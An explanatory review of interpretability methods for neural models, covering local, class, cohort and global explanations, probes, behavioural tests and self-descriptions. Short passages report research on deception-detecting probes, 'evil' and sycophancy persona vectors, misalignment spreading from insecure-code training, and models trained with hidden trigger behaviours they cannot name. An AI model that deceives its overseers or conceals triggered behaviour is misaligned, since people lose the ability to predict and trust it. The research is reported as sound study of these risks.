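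In one case, a small Llama model gave a muddled answer to a question that followed the label "Passage", and part of that label had a negative score. When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the answer became coherent. This is a useful check on the explanation, but they tested only seven prompts on eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters each.

A single set of scores for a response can also miss a prompt word's influence. If the word makes one response token more likely and another less likely by the same amount, its effects cancel in the sum. Someone who cares about one claim in a long answer should explain the tokens in that claim.

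### Are local explanations just anecdotes?

Critics often call local explanations anecdotes. The scores for "never" describe one review out of the thousands a classifier might process, and the classifier could treat the same word differently in the next review. People also tend to show the explanations they find striking, which readers may take as typical. These critics say that anyone who wants to know how a model behaves should study many inputs.

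One local explanation can't establish that a model usually or always does something, and neither can ten that somebody picked by hand. SP-LIME is meant to reduce this problem by choosing a representative set. But one case can disprove a general claim. If a company says that its model never uses a person's postcode, a single faithful explanation in which the postcode changed the decision shows that the company is wrong.

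Some questions are also about a single case, so the answer doesn't need to generalise. Someone who wants the reasons for one rejected loan application may learn nothing from a summary of how the model treats applicants in general. Madsen and colleagues see accountability for harmful mistakes as perhaps the core motivation for explaining models, and they cite EU data protection law as the leading example of a growing "right to explanation".

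This defence makes the accuracy of each explanation more important. A researcher who averages thousands of explanations can tolerate some bad ones, but the loan applicant has only one. In Nguyen's experiment, the token rankings did better than random rankings for 91% of the tokens explained, in a test that deletes the top-ranked tokens first. That is a good result for the method overall, but for the other 9% the explanation was no better than chance on that test. The applicant would need someone to run the test on their own case to find out whether their explanation did better than chance.

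## What does a class explanation tell you, and what counts as a class?

Madsen and colleagues see class explanations as a useful middle ground between local and global ones. They share the view that local explanations are only anecdotes, and they think global explanations can be too abstract for readers to connect with anything specific. A class explanation avoids the first problem by covering many predictions and the second by staying tied to one class. They call class explanations underrepresented and want researchers to study them as much as the other two types.

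Tying an explanation to a class helps more when readers know what the class means. Almost everyone knows what "positive" means for a film review, but the grades of an eye disease mean little to anyone except doctors.

Some later classifications leave out class explanations. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability research on language models, includes only local and global explanations, and so does *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*. One reason may be that "class" can mean either an output of the model or a group of inputs. Older methods for explaining image classifiers show how the two meanings differ.

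### A picture of a class

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explained the same image classifier in two ways. The network learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million photos. For an image I and a class c, such as "goose", it computes a score S_c(I), which softmax turns into a probability.

To picture a class, the program starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase

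S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

The second term discourages extreme pixel values, and λ sets how strongly. The network's weights stay fixed. The program produces an artificial image that shows what raises the class score, often with several aspects of the object's appearance mixed together. Simonyan and colleagues used the score instead of the probability because lowering the scores of other classes would also raise the probability.

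The other explanation is a saliency map, which starts from a real photo. The program computes the gradient of the score S_c with respect to each pixel and ignores the sign, so the map is brightest where a small change would affect the score most.

For a very simple model, the two explanations are almost the same. Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and the class score is 4a − 2b. With λ = 1, the best image has a = 2 and b = −1, half of each weight. The saliency map is 4 and 2 for every photo, because the gradient never changes. In a neural network the gradient depends on the photo, so each saliency map describes only one photo, unlike the class picture, which doesn't depend on any photo.

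The class picture doesn't rely on a few hand-picked photos. But it may not resemble any real photo, so it doesn't show how often the network uses those features in practice. The program also finds only a local optimum, so a different starting image might lead to a different picture.

### Stripes and zebras

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that uses real photos to measure how a concept chosen by the user affects a class. The paper's main example is the effect of stripes on the class "zebra".

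The user first collects photos of striped things and some random photos. The program runs the network on both sets and records the activations at one layer. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v at right angles to the boundary points towards "striped". For a photo x, the sensitivity of class k to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for the photo, and h_k computes the score of class k from them. S(x) is positive if moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of photos with the label k for which this is true:

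TCAV = |{x ∈ X_k : S(x) > 0}| / |X_k|

X_k is the set of those photos. If S(x) is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra photos, the score is 0.8.

The TCAV score doesn't reflect the size of each sensitivity, so it can mislead. If S(x) is 0.01 for 90 photos and −5 for the other ten, the score is 0.9, although the average sensitivity is about −0.49.

Another risk is that even a random set of photos produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the linear classifier, typically 500 times, with different random photos each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras.

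The remaining concepts included stripes for zebras and red for fire engines. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they knew roughly what the network relied on. They wrote captions such as "cab" on photos of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks on versions of this dataset with different shares of wrong captions. They then removed the captions from the test photos. If a network still classified the photos well, it must have been using the object, not the caption. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely matched these results.

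Saliency maps did much worse in an experiment with 50 people. For each judgement, a participant looked at four photos with their maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. Participants were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong. This supports the view that people struggle to reach conclusions about a class from a few local explanations. But no one in the experiment had to interpret TCAV scores, so it doesn't show that people would do better with those.

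A medical example better supports explaining each class separately. The model graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who advised Kim and colleagues wanted the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. A single summary of all five grades could easily have missed the problem, because the same aneurysms are a good sign of grade 2.

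Kim and colleagues call TCAV's results global explanations for each class, so even this standard example has no settled category.

### "The nurse said that"

The survey's one class method comes from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020). Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, a drug may affect patients' health indirectly by giving them headaches that lead them to take aspirin, which also affects their health. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early text-generating model, and treated the model's internal parts as the intermediate steps.

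They gave the model the prompt "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Then they replaced "nurse" with "man", an intervention they call set-gender.

| Prompt | Probability of "he" | Probability of "she" | Ratio of "he" to "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Even an unbiased model would have a nonzero total effect. If "he" and "she" were equally likely after "nurse", the ratio would start at 1, and a change to 13.1 would still give a total effect of 12.1.

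The natural indirect effect measures how much of the change passes through one part of the model. The program leaves "nurse" in the prompt but sets that part to the value it would have if the prompt had said "man":

NIE = average over prompts u of [ y(u, with z as for "man") / y(u) − 1 ]

In this formula, y is the ratio and z is the part under study. For stereotypically male professions, "woman" replaces the profession and the ratio is inverted. If changing one neuron raised the ratio for the nurse prompt from 0.14 to 0.21, the neuron's indirect effect on that prompt would be 0.5.

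Vig and colleagues used set-gender to study neurons, with 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. They ran a separate experiment on attention heads, which control how much the model draws on each earlier word. Its prompts were sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If the model takes "she" to be the nurse, "was caring" is a likely continuation, and if it takes "she" to be the farmer, "was screaming" is more likely. The intervention here changes "she" to "he". Madsen and colleagues merge the two experiments in their summary.

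The smallest standard version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, and changing ten of them had as much effect as changing all 144. The first six heads the search selected were in two neighbouring layers in the middle of the model. Many of the remaining heads reduced the effect.

Similarly, 4% of the neurons were enough to match the effect of all of them. But the neurons' effects depended heavily on one another. When Vig and colleagues changed the neurons one at a time, the effects added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when they changed all of them together. Ranking neurons by their individual effects therefore misses most of their combined effect. The attention heads acted much more independently.

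An engineer can use these results to see where to intervene to reduce the bias. Someone who only wants to know how the model treats nurses would learn more from the two rows of probabilities.

### A class as an output or as a group of inputs

The methods described so far differ both in the output they explain and in the inputs they cover.

| Explanation | Output | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Class picture | Score of one class | Any image the program can build |
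| Saliency map | Score of one class | One photo |
| TCAV score | Score of one class | Photos with that class label |
| Natural indirect effect | Ratio of two possible continuations | A set of prompts |

The saliency map and word attributions are local, yet each explains the score of a single class. Both the gradient formula and LIME require the user to name a class c, so a list of important words for one film review explains how the model scores one class. If "class" means an output, it is a separate choice that applies to both local and global explanations, rather than a step between one input and all inputs.

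In Fossemò and colleagues' definition, an explanation imitates a model f on a region A of inputs. Treating a class as an output replaces f with the score for that class but doesn't specify A. Treating a class as a group of inputs limits A to the inputs with a certain label but doesn't specify which output to explain. TCAV combines both meanings, which is probably why it seems such a natural example of a class explanation.

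The argument for the middle category switches between these meanings. Madsen and colleagues put concept explanations in the class category because researchers analyse only one class or a few, which concerns outputs. But their claim that class explanations are not anecdotal depends on how many inputs an explanation covers. A saliency map for "zebra" concerns only one class, but it is as anecdotal as any other explanation of a single photo.

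The two meanings can also give different answers. Suppose a collection has 100 positive film reviews and 100 negative ones, and moving the activations towards "comedy" would raise the "positive" score for 80 of the positive reviews but only 20 of the negative ones. For the reviews labelled "positive", the TCAV score is 0.8, so comedy seems to push the output towards "positive". For all 200 reviews, the share is 0.5, so comedy has no consistent effect on the same output.

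If a class means one of the model's outputs, explaining one class is hardly narrower than explaining the whole model when there are only two labels. The probability of "negative" is always 1 minus the probability of "positive", so explaining "positive" for every review would explain the whole classifier. Focusing on one class narrows the explanation much more for a network with 1,000 classes.

When a class is a group of inputs, the inputs can be grouped by their correct labels or by the model's predictions. TCAV uses the correct labels, so "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" falls among the negative reviews even though the model classifies it as positive. To find out what the model's positive predictions have in common, one would group the reviews by prediction instead.

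### What is a class when the output is free text?

For a text generator, the closest equivalent to a class label is the next token. This gives tens of thousands of classes, most of them uninteresting by themselves. Vig and colleagues compared two tokens, "he" and "she", because the pair gives information about gender. They note that one could also compare the probabilities of all possible next words, but this would make the effect on gender bias harder to isolate.

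A single token can also have more than one meaning. Vig and colleagues used "they" as a gender-neutral pronoun in some tests. After "The accountant said that", the word could refer to the accountant or to several other people, and we can't tell which from the token's probability.

Phrases are less ambiguous but harder to score. Vig and colleagues scored "was caring" by taking the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If the tokens had probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, the phrase would score 0.1, the square root of their product. Using the mean keeps longer phrases from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. The score still covers only one wording, and a model could express the same idea in many others.

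Researchers can avoid relying on exact wording by treating a behaviour or character trait as the class. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure can extract a vector from just a verbal description of the trait.

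Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used a version of this procedure. They wrote some prompts that encourage a trait and others that discourage it. A second language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and also checked that the text made sense. They kept the responses that passed both tests and averaged the activations of each group. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

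v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the average for responses that show the trait, and h̄⁻ the average for responses that show its opposite. To test the vector, they added a multiple of it to the activations while the model responded to neutral prompts and measured how much the trait score rose.

A persona vector resembles the vector in TCAV, but it represents the class itself, whereas TCAV's vector represents a concept, such as "striped", that might explain the class "zebra". Moving the model's activations along the persona vector for "evil" makes its responses more evil, but the vector doesn't show which prompts, or which words in them, would have that effect by themselves.

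A trait also covers a very wide range of inputs. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes persona vectors as changing a model's behaviour in almost all contexts. It says that training models only to write insecure code made them misbehave much more generally because the training shifted them along the "evil" direction. This kind of explanation covers one kind of output but applies to nearly every prompt, so it is close to global in terms of inputs.

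The boundaries of such a class depend on how researchers describe it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define "evil" as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people, and their example of an evil response is advice to keep the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet and return the wallet empty. *Steering at the Source* (2026) adds that the harm must come from malice and hatred. The wallet advice is dishonest but seems more greedy than malicious, so it might not count as evil under the second definition.

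Even a fixed description can yield more than one working vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied 17 saved versions of one model from different stages of its training. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of the initial training, and these vectors also increased the traits in the finished chat model. Yet the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of initial training (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Other ways of eliciting a trait also produced effective vectors, and each brought out different facets of the trait.

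A film-review classifier has the same two labels no matter who explains it, but a researcher who explains a trait, such as evil, has to define the class as well. Two papers that disagree about what makes a model evil may therefore be explaining different things. Readers need to see each paper's description of the trait, the judge's instructions, and the score at which a response counts as evil.

### Cohorts

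*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) puts cohort explanations between local and global ones, where Madsen and colleagues put class explanations. In their scheme, a cohort can be a subgroup of a dataset or a region of the model's decision space, so a shared label is only one way to choose the group of inputs.

Cohorts can be useful for finding mistakes. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, reviewed 15 studies in which people used explanations to correct a language classifier. Ten of the studies used only local explanations, two used only global ones and three used both. Local explanations take a lot of work because people have to inspect them one at a time, while global explanations may hide the details of a fault. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggested explaining groups of predictions instead, such as all the false positives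 of a class, but knew of no debugging study that had tried it.

For the class "positive", the false positives are the negative reviews that the model classifies as positive, including the one about the suspense drama. No single label identifies this group, because it depends on both the correct label and the prediction. A group can also consist of examples that share certain features (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*).

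In football, the natural groups to explain are players and teams rather than the model's classes. Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek (2023), in *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer*, worked with models that predict whether a shot will become a goal. The classes are "goal" and "no goal", but a coach wants to know about a particular player or team. Cavus and colleagues explain each of a player's shots and combine the results, because one shot is too little to judge a player by and an explanation of all shots in the dataset isn't specific to that player. They mention training a new model on the player's shots alone, but an explanation of that model might not hold for the original.

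A class can be too broad. In Vig and colleagues' study, the average total effect for the smallest standard GPT-2 was 112 overall, but 129 for stereotypically female professions and only 15 for stereotypically male ones. Both groups involve the same two pronouns, so separating the results only by output would miss the difference.

Cohort explanations have no agreed place between local and global. Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* that cohort explanations can count as global if we treat the subgroup as a population of its own, or as local if we explain each member and group the explanations.

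You can also define a cohort by a condition, without listing its members. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) gives the example of a decision tree that predicts whether a cup of water is liquid. The tree adds the room temperature to the warmth from a heater and answers "liquid" if the total is between 0 and 100 degrees Celsius. A local explanation would need both numbers, but the REASONX software can also explain the prediction when the user specifies only that the room is at −10. The water is then liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees.

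This answer holds for every input that meets the condition, whereas a TCAV score of 0.8 means that a fifth of the inputs are exceptions. However, REASONX works only on decision trees. To explain a neural network, the user first has to train a tree that imitates it, and the answer may be wrong for the network wherever their predictions differ.

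## What does a global explanation tell you?

A global explanation, as Madsen and colleagues use the term, summarises only one aspect of a model, so readers need to know which one. That aspect may be how the model relates words to one another, what kinds of input it gets wrong, what information its activations contain, which rewordings change its predictions, or what activates a single neuron. Researchers also combine local explanations into global ones and trace a model's internal computation, which raises separate problems.

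### Words between "he" and "she"

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word before the model has taken the rest of the sentence into account. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a map of the embeddings shows how the model relates words. Such maps usually reduce each embedding from hundreds of numbers to two or three, and the pattern that stands out may not be the one the researcher cares about.

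Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, avoided this by choosing the direction themselves. They used a popular set of embeddings trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. They subtracted the embedding of "he" from that of "she" and measured how far each occupation lies along the resulting direction:

score(w) = w · (she − he) / ‖she − he‖

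A high score means the word is closer to "she". The occupations with the highest scores were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those with the lowest were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege".

Ten people in the United States also judged whether each occupation was stereotypically male or female. The rank correlation between their ratings and the scores was 0.51 (1 would mean the same order). Embeddings trained with a different algorithm on different text ranked the occupations similarly to the first set, with a correlation of 0.81. The direction therefore seems to capture a real stereotype that isn't specific to one newspaper archive, but 0.51 is too low to trust every word's score.

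The same direction can explain links between words whose definitions have nothing to do with gender. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football". When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from "receptionist" and "softball", the similarity between the two words fell by 67%.

A word has the same embedding in every sentence, so these scores don't show what the rest of the model does with that embedding. Later layers could strengthen the stereotype or cancel it. Finding out how a model continues "The nurse said that" requires running the model, as Vig and colleagues did. Madsen and colleagues regret that nearly all vocabulary explanations of neural networks cover only the embeddings.

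### Trap sentences

A behavioural test looks for patterns in a model's answers without looking inside the model. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right just by checking that the first sentence contains every word of the second. But it would also wrongly answer that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge".

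McCoy and colleagues suspected that models used three shortcuts of this kind. They wrote templates to generate HANS, a dataset of 30,000 sentence pairs. Each shortcut gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The models they tested included BERT, an early language model that was among the best at the time.

| Shortcut: a sentence implies... | Example where the shortcut fails | BERT's accuracy where it works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
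|---|---|---|---|
| anything made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

On an ordinary test of the same task, BERT scored 84%. Madsen and colleagues give slightly different figures of 17%, 5% and 17% on the trap sentences and 83% on the ordinary test. These results are too old to predict how today's models would do, but they show how a set of test scores can be an explanation.

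BERT nearly always said that the first sentence implied the second, but its six HANS scores average about 55%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. Someone who saw only that average might conclude that BERT was guessing. The average over the trap sentences alone, about 12%, would show that BERT had a serious problem but not which sentences caused it. With the breakdown, a reader can look at a new pair of sentences and predict BERT's answer.

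Online workers also made mistakes on HANS, getting 76% right. But they did about equally well whether or not the shortcuts gave the right answer, so the shortcuts probably didn't cause their mistakes.

The breakdown also suggested looking for the cause in BERT's training data for the task, which contained 2,158 examples that fitted the first shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built like those in HANS, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six groups, partly because it had learned the templates. When they left out passive traps, such as the one about the doctor and the actor, from the new examples, BERT still got none of those traps right.

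### Reading grammar from activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations. To train one, a researcher runs the language model on sentences in which people have labeled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and saves the activations for every word. The probe learns to predict the labels from these activations, while the language model's weights stay fixed. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about parts of speech in some form.

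Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used probes to find out where in BERT such information is. Their probes received a mixture of all the layers:

h_i = γ Σ_ℓ s_ℓ h_i^(ℓ)

Here h_i^(ℓ) is the list of activations for token i at layer ℓ, and γ is a scaling factor. The weights s_ℓ add up to 1, and the probe learns them along with its other parameters. A large weight suggests that a layer is useful for the task. Tenney and colleagues summarised the weights by their centre of gravity, Σ_ℓ ℓ s_ℓ. If layers 0, 1 and 2 had weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the centre of gravity would be 1.1.

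In the 24-layer version of BERT, part of speech had the lowest position, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, who did what to whom, and which expressions refer to the same thing. Older, hand-designed language software handled these tasks in much the same order.

As a check, Tenney and colleagues gave the probes one more layer at a time and recorded how much each layer helped. The tasks came in the same order, but at different layers. For many tasks, the biggest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The order of the tasks is therefore a safer conclusion than any claim that a particular layer processes grammar.

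A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Other research had shown that BERT could make verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet McCoy and colleagues found that BERT got 0% on HANS sentences that swapped the two, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

### Did the probe just learn the task?

A probe might score well because it is powerful enough to learn the task from almost any activations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only predict them by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy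 on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, another early language model.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes' accuracies on the real labels are almost identical, so accuracy alone would not show how much the large probe can memorise. Madsen and colleagues overstate the problem when they report that probes do equally well on random labels unless the probes are extraordinarily small, because the ordinary linear probe did 26 points worse on random labels than on real ones.

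Measuring selectivity can reverse a conclusion about the model. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0 vs. 31.4). The probe's higher accuracy on the first layer may just reflect that individual words are easier to recognise there.

Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task, so the best possible probe just memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels fell substantially when the probe read activations from an untrained model. Selectivity therefore depends partly on the activations, although it was meant to measure only what the probe could do alone.

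*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) addresses the original problem by measuring how much effort it takes to predict the labels with a probe. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and almost 0 for 0.99. Alice also has to send Bob the probe, and a more complicated probe takes more bits to send.

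In the version that is easier to implement, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first small block of labels without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | activations)

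where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, the probe becomes good after a few examples and the total stays small.

For ELMo's first layer, a large probe was 97.5% accurate on the real labels and 91.9% accurate on the random ones. The description lengths differed much more, at 96 and 515 kilobits. The advantage of using description length is even clearer in the layer below, where the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The real labels still took far fewer bits, 173 kilobits compared with 302. The results were also similar for probes of different sizes, so researchers had less need to search for the right size.

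Researchers still use both checks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task by assigning random parts of speech to the words in its dataset. Sun describes two ways to compute description length and cites evidence that the block-by-block method gives much tighter estimates than one that directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe.

The properties that probes look for have changed more. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deception in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. With the threshold set to wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still considered this too unreliable for a robust defence. A probe's output on one response is local, but its accuracy over many responses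 is evidence about the model in general.

### Rewordings that break a model

A rule can state directly what a model will do. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for simple replacements that keep a text's meaning but make the model's answer wrong. Their program paraphrases a sentence by translating it into other languages and back, and keeps the paraphrases that change the prediction. It then turns these changes into general rules and selects those that work on many inputs without duplicating one another. People check that the rules preserve the meaning.

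The flip rate of a rule is the share of correct predictions that become wrong when the program applies the rule. For a classifier of film reviews, replacing "is" with "was" had a flip rate of 4%. For example, the classifier changed its label for "Ray Charles is legendary" from positive to negative. Replacing "movie" with "film" had a flip rate of 2%. For a question-answering model, adding a second question mark had a flip rate of 3%. The model correctly gave the length of the Rhine as 1,230 km, but answered "more than 1,050,000" when the question ended in "??".

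These rules caused the models to make three to four times as many mistakes as rules written by experts did. They also helped to repair the models. Ribeiro and colleagues applied 16 of the rules to the film-review training data and retrained the classifier. Its error rate on reviews changed by the rules fell from 12.6% to 3.4%, with no significant change on ordinary reviews.

The rules explain only one weakness, however. A flip rate of 4% doesn't show why "was" matters or how the model classifies the other 96% of reviews.

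### Rules for single neurons

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) studied a network trained on natural language inference and wrote rules for when its neurons are active. The rules combine simple facts with "and", "or" and "not". A fact might be that the first sentence contains "man", or that the two sentences share more than 75% of their words.

They scored each rule R for neuron n by its intersection over union:

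IoU(n, R) = (inputs where n is active and R is true) / (inputs where n is active or R is true)

If a neuron is active on 100 inputs, a rule is true for 80, and both hold for 60, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. The program starts with single facts, keeps the ten best, extends each with another fact, and again keeps the ten best. This search can miss the best rule. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) gives an algorithm guaranteed to find it.

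Several neurons responded when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not the second, and pushed the model towards "contradiction". Another responded when the sentences shared most of their words, much like the first shortcut in HANS. But the rule for this neuron scored only 0.118, so calling it an "overlap neuron" leaves out most of what it does.

A high score can also be misleading. One rule scored 0.586 for a neuron that Mu and Andreas labelled "unclear". The rule required little more than a noun in the first sentence and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second, which is true of almost any pair of sentences. When a rule is nearly always true, its score is roughly the share of inputs on which the neuron is active.

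In this network, the higher a neuron's explanation score, the less accurate the model tended to be when that neuron was active (correlation −0.60). For an image classifier, the correlation was positive (0.31). Mu and Andreas suggest that a model can't tell from a few words whether one sentence implies another, so a neuron that a short rule describes well is probably following a bad shortcut.

Madsen and colleagues object that it's unclear how much a selected neuron affects the output. That is a fair criticism of the score, which only compares a neuron with the input. But Mu and Andreas chose neurons in the last hidden layer, where a single weight connects each neuron to each class. They also used the rules to write inputs that changed the model's predictions in the expected way.

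### Models that describe themselves

Text-generating models allow another kind of global explanation, because people can ask them how they tend to behave. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky options in economic decisions or writing insecure code. The examples never described the behaviour, but the models could describe it after training. One that had learned to write insecure code described its code as insecure.

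This explanation is very abstract and covers many inputs. It also comes from the model itself, which makes it tempting to believe. The researchers could check the descriptions in these experiments because they had trained the behaviour into the models. They would have to test the model's behaviour separately to check a description of an unintended tendency.

The descriptions can also omit the most important condition. Betley and colleagues trained some models to behave unusually only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. These models could sometimes report that they had a hidden behaviour, but by default they couldn't name the trigger. A user would then know about the behaviour without being able to predict when it would occur.

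Some reports are more precise. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options such as flats or holidays using randomly chosen weights for features like natural light and quiet. The models could then report roughly how much weight they gave each feature, and further training made the reports more accurate.

### Too abstract to explain a case?

Tenney and colleagues' own results support the complaint that global explanations can be too abstract to explain a specific case. On average, BERT represented what kind of thing a name refers to before it represented who did what to whom. But in a sentence that began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a city. They switched to the sports team only after they had labelled it as the thing being "smoked", so the average order would give the wrong explanation of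 this sentence.

The HANS breakdown has the same problem on a smaller scale. BERT's 16% on the first kind of trap combines 39% on sentences with "and", such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", with 0% on passives. Splitting the results further helps, but each group still contains sentences that differ from its average.

The main argument for global explanations is that some faults can be recognized only as patterns across many predictions. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a dataset for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Patients with asthma died less often, because doctors knew they were at high risk and treated them sooner. A model trained on these data could learn the rule that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous. A hospital that discovered this rule would have good reason not to use the model, even before explaining any individual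 prediction.

Global explanations also differ in how easily a reader can check them against individual examples. The rule that replaces "is" with "was" comes with reviews on which it changes the model's prediction, so anyone can try it on a new review in a few seconds. The centre of gravity for part of speech is a single number for a whole dataset, so a reader can't test it on an individual sentence.

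## Can explanations of single predictions be combined into an explanation of the whole model?

Some local explanations combine usefully, but the result usually loses information, and a good global explanation can still be wrong about a single case. If local explanations added up to class explanations without loss, and these to a global one, anyone could check a global explanation case by case.

One local explanation is not enough to explain the whole model. In the flu example from O'Reilly's *Introduction to local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME)*, the symptoms that explain one patient's diagnosis probably don't explain the model's predictions for every patient.

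### Choosing which reviews to explain

SP-LIME chooses a few predictions whose explanations together represent the model. The reader sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to look at. The program runs LIME on every input and records the results in a table W, where W_ij is the size of word j's weight in the explanation of input i, ignoring its sign. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues define the global importance of a word as

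I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

The program then looks for a set V of at most B inputs with the highest coverage:

c(V) = Σ_j I_j · 1[W_ij > 0 for some i in V]

The last factor is 1 if the word appears in at least one of the chosen explanations and 0 otherwise, so showing the same word twice does not raise the score.

Here are invented weights for three reviews:

| | "dull" | "plot" | "charming" |
|---|---|---|---|
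| Review 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Review 2 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Review 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Global importance | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With a budget of two, the program first picks review 1, which covers "dull" and "plot" for a total of 1.3. Review 2 would now add nothing, because the reader has already seen "dull". Review 3 adds 0.5, so the program picks it, even though "charming" matters less overall than "dull".

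This step-by-step choice is a shortcut. Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. But the shortcut always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

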